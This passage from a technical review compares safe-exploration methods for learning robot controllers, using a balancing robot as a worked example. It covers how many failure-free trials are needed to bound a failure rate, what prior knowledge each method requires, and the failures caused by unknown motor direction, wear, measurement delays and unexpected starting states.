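Caution saves money only if one failure costs more than about 11 ordinary trials. The balancing robot costs $1.10 per trial, so its threshold is about $12.50. Caution would save money if a fall cost $200, but not if it cost $5.

This is a lower bound, because the 120 trials cover only ordinary SafeOpt tuning and the search for rescue states. The method then needed more trials to find a second safe region and tune the gains there. If these took another 60 trials, a failure would have to cost more than 18 ordinary trials. The failure-tolerant figures cover trials only up to the best result, and a user would not know at the time that it was the best. They also come from only two runs, which give thresholds of 9 and 15 when calculated separately.

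The team chose to devote 100 trials to rescue states. The theory requires the program to enlarge the rescue region as far as possible, but in practice an engineer can stop earlier. The fallback would then interrupt more of the later trials, so stopping early may save fewer trials than it seems to.

Cautious methods don't always need more trials. On the same pendulum, SafeOpt alone found a controller that was only slightly worse, in 20 trials and with no failures. The failure-tolerant method used more trials, so SafeOpt was more economical even if failures are treated as harmless. The safe search was also the fastest of the three methods in the heat pump simulation. Finding the slightly better pendulum controller cautiously took more trials because it lay beyond an unsafe region.

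### What a clean record proves

Suppose a finished controller fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out every failure rate that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate it leaves open is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

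| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A controller with no failures in 40 trials may still fail about 7% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. That is 50 hours of testing at one minute per trial, or 250 hours at the heat pump's 300 seconds. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total, with no further failures, to reach the same conclusion. So checking for rare failures can take far longer than learning. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a machine that performs its task 1,000 times a day would fail about once a day.

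This calculation does not apply directly to learning trials without failures. The drone's 30 flights had no failures, but they tested different gains, so the calculation cannot bound the failure rate of the final gains. The flights do provide some evidence about the learning method, but for that purpose the whole run counts as one trial. A single clean run is consistent with a probability of up to 95% that a run will include a failure, and five clean runs, as in one of the race-car studies, are consistent with up to 45%. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt with the usual shortcut had violations in about 4% of runs. Ruling out a rate that high would take 74 clean runs, or 1,480 trials at 20 trials per run.

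Fifty successes in 50 checks rule out failure rates above 5.8% if the team tests only one version of the controller. The evidence is weaker if the team tests several versions during training and reports the first one to pass. A version that fails 5% of the time has an 8% chance of passing 50 checks in a row, and with four such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 27%. Every check in Liu and colleagues' main experiments also used the same arrangement of objects, so the results do not show how well the arms would perform with a different one.

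Showing a large difference between two controllers takes far fewer trials than measuring either one's success rate precisely. In the block-insertion task with turned blocks, the combined controller succeeded 15 times out of 20 and the hand-made one twice, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the combined controller's success rate is wide, from 51% to 91%.

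Simulation makes it practical to run many checks. Mestres and colleagues simulated 4,096 squatting humanoids at once, enough to complete 3,000 ten-second trials in a single batch. If none of the trials failed, that would put an upper bound on the simulated robot's failure rate, but the real robot may fail for reasons the simulator leaves out.

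## What each route must know in advance and where both fail

A clean record can support a controller only after the machine has run it. Before the first trial there is no record, so the case for safety has to rest on prior knowledge. No method can avoid this, for the following reasons:

1. The program has to choose a first command. Sending no command is a choice too, and an unstable machine may fall under it.
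2. A guarantee must hold for every machine that the program cannot rule out.
3. Before the first command the program has no data, so only prior knowledge can rule anything out.
4. Without prior knowledge, some possible machine breaks its limits whatever the command.

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, make this point for machines of the same form as the balancing robot:

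next x = ax + bu + w

Here a and b are unknown. At a lean of 0.5, the command −0.35 suits a robot with a = 1.2 and b = 1, but with a = 10 the next lean would be 4.65. For any lean and command that are not both zero, some values of a and b would make the next lean similarly large. If both are zero, the robot stays within 0.1 of upright for one step whatever a and b are, but that step gives no information about either number.

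Vague knowledge of a machine may not help an engineer explore it safely. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) consider machines whose state is described by several numbers, so a matrix replaces a. An engineer might know only that this matrix has rank one, which strongly restricts how the machine can move. Yet for any nonzero starting state, some rank-one matrix carries it to any other given state in one step, so this knowledge does not show that any nonzero starting state is safe.

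### When the direction of the motor is unknown

Suppose the engineer knows everything about the balancing robot except which way the motor is wired. The factor a is 1.2, and b is either 1 or −1.

At a lean of 0.9, the robot stays within its limit only if the command is −0.18 or lower (for b = 1) or 0.18 or higher (for b = −1). No command satisfies both conditions. Sending no command also breaks the limit, because the lean then grows to 1.08 even without a disturbance.

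At a lean of 0.1, the program can send u = 0.3. The next lean is between 0.32 and 0.52 if b = 1, and between −0.28 and −0.08 if b = −1. Both ranges are safe and they do not overlap, so the program can tell the sign of b from a single measurement and then use the usual controller with that sign.

In general, a command is safe for both directions if 1.2|x| + |u| + 0.1 ≤ 1. It is certain to reveal the direction only if |u| is more than 0.1, because otherwise a disturbance could hide its effect. The starting lean therefore decides what the program can do:

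| Lean at the start | Available commands |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.67 | A safe test that is certain to reveal the direction |
| 0.67 to 0.75 | Commands that are safe for one step but may reveal nothing |
| Above 0.75 | None that is safe for both directions |

Starting at a lean of 0.7 is too risky even though the first step is safe, because the program may learn nothing from that step and the robot may reach a lean of 0.85, where no safe command is left. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every controller tried during learning to be safe for an unlimited time. Waiting is also risky, because a safe test may soon no longer exist. Under a steady push of 0.1, a robot that starts upright and receives no commands leans 0.54 after four steps and 0.74 after five.

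Learning may thus start only in states where every machine not yet ruled out would stay within its limits, which is how Ahmadi and colleagues define the permitted starting states. Each measurement rules out some machines, so this set can only grow. For example, once the motor's direction is known, the robot may start from any lean up to 1.

They also let the program choose the starting state and the command together. For linear machines without disturbances, their algorithm either identifies the machine through safe tests or proves that no series of safe tests could. If safe learning is possible, it needs no more measurements than the number of state numbers plus the number of commands, which is two for the balancing robot. But somebody must be able to place the machine in the chosen state.

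#### Trying both directions

Control theorists have long studied machines whose command direction is unknown. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every linear machine of this kind with one command and one output. Nussbaum disproved the conjecture. *Funnel control* (2023) describes a controller that multiplies the output by

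N(k) = k² cos k

where k rises as long as the output is away from zero. N then swings between positive and negative values of growing size, so the controller pushes in both directions until one of them works.

The output eventually approaches zero, but it may exceed a limit on the way. Suppose the robot's lean follows dx/dt = 0.2x + u, and k starts at zero and rises at the rate x². N then has the wrong sign at first. In this model, a lean of 0.1 grows to about 1.26 before the controller brings it back, and a real robot would have fallen by then.

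*Proxy Control Barrier Functions* (2025) combines a function of this type with a barrier function. In simulation, the method kept an angle within 20 degrees although the target swung to 30 degrees and the controller was not given the effect of its command. This is consistent with the example at 0.9, because a controller that acts continuously can reverse a wrong command before the machine has moved far, whereas the balancing robot's program gets no measurement of the effect until a whole step has passed. If the robot took ten measurements in that time, a lean of 0.9 would grow only to about 0.92 before the first measurement, apart from disturbances, which could leave room for a brief test.

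Another option is to allow some failures. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives an algorithm that finds all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps. It needs less prior knowledge because it may try some of those actions.

### Safe controllers that teach the program nothing

An initial safe controller solves the problem of the first step, but its data may not show what else is safe. Under u = −0.7x, the robot follows

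next x = (a − 0.7b)x + w

The program can learn from this that a − 0.7b is 0.5. Both a = 1.2 with b = 1 and a = −0.2 with b = −1 fit that equation, so the program cannot determine which way the motor pushes, however long the controller runs.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose every action the program knows to be safe is worse than the best action by at least c, and trying these actions gives no information about whether any other action is safe. A program that guarantees safety then loses at least c in every round.

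The program can escape by adding small test commands to the safe controller, provided it knows how large they may be. If b is 1 or −1, tests of up to 0.4 are safe. If b could be as large as 4, a test of 0.4 could move the lean by 1.6, so the safe size falls to 0.1. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) therefore assumes a starting controller that stays below the cost limit by a known margin. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds the same assumption in much of the work on safe fallbacks, usually with a bound on how badly a single step can violate the constraint.

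Obeying a limit can provide useful data. If large disturbances often push the robot towards its limit, the program must repeatedly send a stronger command than its usual rule would give. The command is then no longer a fixed multiple of the lean, so the program can estimate a and b separately. Schiffer and Janson prove that, with large enough disturbances, the total performance lost to learning over T steps grows roughly like √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

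They also show that narrow ranges for a and b can replace the initial safe controller. Suppose the engineer knows that a is between 1.05 and 1.35 and b is between 0.85 and 1.15. The engineer can then use u = −(a/b)x with any pair in these ranges, and their formula guarantees that the robot stays within its limit. If both ranges are wider by 0.05 at each end, an unlucky choice of a = 1.4 and b = 0.8 gives a gain of 1.75. On a robot with a = 1.0 and b = 1.2, this gain turns a lean of 1 into −1.1. A choice from the middle of the ranges would still be safe.

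### Who can supply the knowledge

| Knowledge | Who uses it | Who can supply it | Can anyone check it before the first trial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial safe controller | Most methods on both routes | Engineers, or the maker's existing settings | By analysis, or from records if it already runs on the machine |
| Smoothness bound | Constrained exploration over settings | Engineers who know the motor's strength, or a detailed simulation | A slope bound sometimes, a norm bound hardly ever |
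| Model | Controller-based learning, and filters on commands | Engineers, or a program with recorded data | Against records, for the conditions they cover |
| Bound on model error | The same methods | Engineers who know the tolerances for mass and friction | Records can refute it but not confirm it |
| Measurable safety limit | Both routes | People who know what damages the machine | Mostly, by testing the sensors while the machine is held still |
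| Way to intervene | Methods with a fallback, and human supervisors | Designers of brakes, tethers and backup controllers | Partly, at rest or at low speed |

The bound on model error is hard to check because a record can only show that it is too small. Suppose an engineer assumes the balancing robot's factor is at most 1.4. If a record shows the lean going from 0.5 to 0.85 without a command, the factor must be at least 1.5, so the bound is too small. But even a thousand records that fit the bound would not prove that it holds for a heavier load or a colder motor.

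Some checks are possible once the starting controller has run. Stenger and colleagues recommend running it several times to estimate the measurement noise. This estimate helps set the error cap that a slope rule needs, although a few runs will probably miss the largest errors.

The form of the controller is also prior knowledge, and engineers often supply more of it than they realise. Stenger and colleagues point out that with a standard controller, the program typically has to learn fewer than ten numbers instead of thousands or millions of network weights, but the controller also limits the best performance the program can reach. By contrast, only three of the 110 hardware studies they reviewed report starting the program with an expectation of how results vary.

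*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, 2024) adds the assumption that controller gains affect the result singly or in small groups, so the program needs fewer trials to tune several connected control loops. On a real electric motor, it found good gains without breaking the hard safety limit. But if many gains interact strongly, its predictions may be wrong for combinations it has not tried.

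Prior knowledge can improve a model as well as protect the machine. Ahmadi and colleagues used eight safe measurements to fit a model of a simulated machine whose state is described by four numbers. Requiring the model to be consistent with what they knew in advance cut its typical prediction error from 0.257 to 0.085.

### Typical failures of each route

| Source of failure | Constrained exploration | Controller-based reinforcement learning |
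| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong assumption | A smoothness bound that is too low certifies an unsafe setting | A model error makes a supposedly stable correction unstable |
| Too much caution | The search never leaves its starting settings | The cap leaves no room for improvement |
| Gap in the guarantee | The true optimum lies beyond an unsafe region | The machine is stable but still crosses a limit |

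### Failures that neither route prevents by itself

#### A hazard missing from the limits

Both routes protect only against the dangers their designers have specified, which is how the filtered humanoid could stay within every limit and still fall. On the balancing robot, both routes would permit a gain of 2 because the lean stays within its limit, even though the robot rocks from side to side before it settles. From a lean of 0.5 without disturbances, the sizes of its commands add up to 5, compared with 0.7 when the gain is 0.7. If the motor overheats, the designers could not have predicted it from the trials or the equation, because both concern only the lean.

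A program can learn about a hazard it wasn't told about only if a sensor or a person reports it. *Learning When Not to Learn* lists outside supervision as a common assumption in work on safe exploration. A supervisor who notices hot plastic can stop the trial and add a temperature limit. This works for damage that builds up slowly, but not for a part that snaps without warning.

#### A machine that changes

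Wear or a change of load can make a correct certificate out of date. Suppose the balancing robot's motor loses 40% of its strength. The safe range of gains shifts from 0.3–2.1 to 0.5–3.5, so a gain of 0.4 is no longer safe. A program that certified 0.4 from earlier trials is now wrong, and so is the range an engineer calculated from the original equation. If the motor loses 60%, the safe range starts at 0.75, and even the initial controller, with its gain of 0.7, cannot keep the robot within its limit. A change of load can have a similar effect, as it did on the simulated arm of Cirrincione and Fagiolini.

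Brunke and colleagues describe two standard approaches from control theory. Robust control uses one fixed controller that works for every expected condition. For a motor that may lose up to 40% of its strength, this means gains from 0.5 to 2.1. Adaptive control keeps estimating the machine's properties and adjusts the controller to them. It can handle a wider range of conditions, but engineers must know what form the change will take in the equations. The estimates also tend to follow the latest measurements too closely and may not converge to the true values.

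Constrained exploration can allow for gradual change by discounting old measurements. Suppose the engineer knows that the margin of any gain falls by at most 0.01 per trial. The program then subtracts 0.01 from an old measurement for each trial since. The first trial at a gain of 0.7 gave a margin of 0.50, of which 0.15 covers the measurement error and the disturbances. The remaining 0.35 lasts 35 trials, and the program must test the gain again before then. The engineer must also know the maximum rate of change in advance, and a sudden break will exceed it.

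Most work on damaged machines aims at recovery. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes a six-legged robot that had to walk again after being damaged. Its program chose among several prior models based on how well they fitted the trials so far. The robot did better with this method than with random trials or a single hand-picked model that did not match the damage. The survey also mentions an extension that weighs the risk of further harm during recovery. Such methods start after the damage, when the old safety certificates may no longer hold.

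#### Delays and gaps between measurements

Suppose the balancing robot's measurements arrive one step late, so that each command responds to the previous lean:

next x = 1.2x − k × previous x + w

With the delay, the robot is stable only for gains between 0.2 and 1. A gain of 1.2, which was the best choice without the delay because it cancelled the lean in one step, now makes the robot swing further and further.

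An engineer who leaves the delay out of the equation will allow this gain of 1.2, and the mistake does not show up in the earlier trials. In those trials, an experimenter holds the robot at a lean of 0.5 before releasing it, so the late measurement is also 0.5. The next lean is therefore 0, and the gain receives a perfect score. If the robot keeps running, its next leans are −0.60, −0.72, −0.14, 0.69 and 1.00, and it hits the floor at the sixth step.

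A longer trial would reveal the problem, but the robot would fall. Measuring the delay first, with the robot on a stand, is safer. The program can then treat the previous lean as part of the state, much as Vignola and colleagues gave their race car's program recent measurements and commands. With a gain of 0.7, a robot that starts upright stays within a lean of 0.6 despite the delay.

Much of the theory leaves this problem out. Brunke and colleagues note that control engineers often design controllers using continuous-time equations, although the program takes measurements at intervals and usually holds each command constant between them. Their review assumes that the program can measure the robot's state directly, though with some noise.

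#### Unexpected starting states

A guarantee for a controller usually covers a stated set of starting states. For example, *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) describes a program that trains a controller entirely in simulation and tests it in randomly drawn scenarios, each with its own starting state and disturbances. If the controller fails in a scenario, the program adds that scenario to the training and searches again for a good controller. The finished controller comes with a certificate that, with a chosen confidence, the probability of a failure is at most ε.

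This method was used to train a simulated humanoid and certify it against falling from its range of starting states. But the certificate depends on how often each kind of start occurs. Suppose a controller fails whenever the robot starts with a large lean, and one in a thousand simulated scenarios starts this way. The controller meets a failure limit of ε = 1%. In a real workplace where one in five starts has a large lean, it would fail 20% of the time.

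Some machines cannot return to a chosen starting state. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, study programs that must begin each update wherever the last one left the machine. They prove that such updates still improve the controller if the machine would go on to visit similar states from there and from the chosen starting state. They leave guarantees of safety during learning to future work.

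The known controller can also be the weak point, since engineers often design it for one operating point. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) describes a program that starts from such a controller and a cautious estimate of which commands are safe. In a small numerical example with 196 samples, it learned to keep the system safe when starting from nearly every state where that was possible. Its controller differed from the optimal one by 2% on average, but it underestimated the set of safe choices by 43%. It had learned the boundary of that set accurately only where that mattered for the task. If someone later starts the machine elsewhere, it may therefore be in a region that the program never learned.

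### Both routes on the same machine

A direct comparison would run both routes on one machine, from the same starting controller and with the same limits, and count the violations. Nobody appears to have published one. *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation* (Funk, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest experiment, in which the TriFinger, a robot with three fingers and nine joints, has to move a small cube to a target position. Three teams had designed controllers for it by hand, and these controllers came first, second and fourth in a 2020 competition. The researchers then used Bayesian optimisation and residual learning to improve such controllers.

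The experiment compares two ways of improving a controller, but it does not compare their safety. The Bayesian optimisation had no safety constraint, and the score depended only on where the cube ended up. The TriFinger is sturdy enough to withstand random commands, so an unsafe trial would have done little damage.

Shared test problems would make the two routes easier to compare. Brunke and colleagues have published a set of simulated tasks for both control and reinforcement-learning methods, and Stenger and colleagues have started a collection for controller tuning. A fair test would also have to include errors in the prior knowledge, because the routes depend on different facts. If the balancing robot's true factor is 1.4 instead of 1.2, the engineer's calculated range includes unsafe gains from 0.3 to 0.5. Constrained exploration is unaffected, since it measures the true margin at a gain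 of 0.7 and certifies only gains from 0.55 to 0.85. But if the motor is twice as strong as the engineer believes, both routes fail. The true safe range is 0.15 to 1.05, while the calculation allows gains up to 2.1 and constrained exploration certifies gains up to 1.35 after its first trial.
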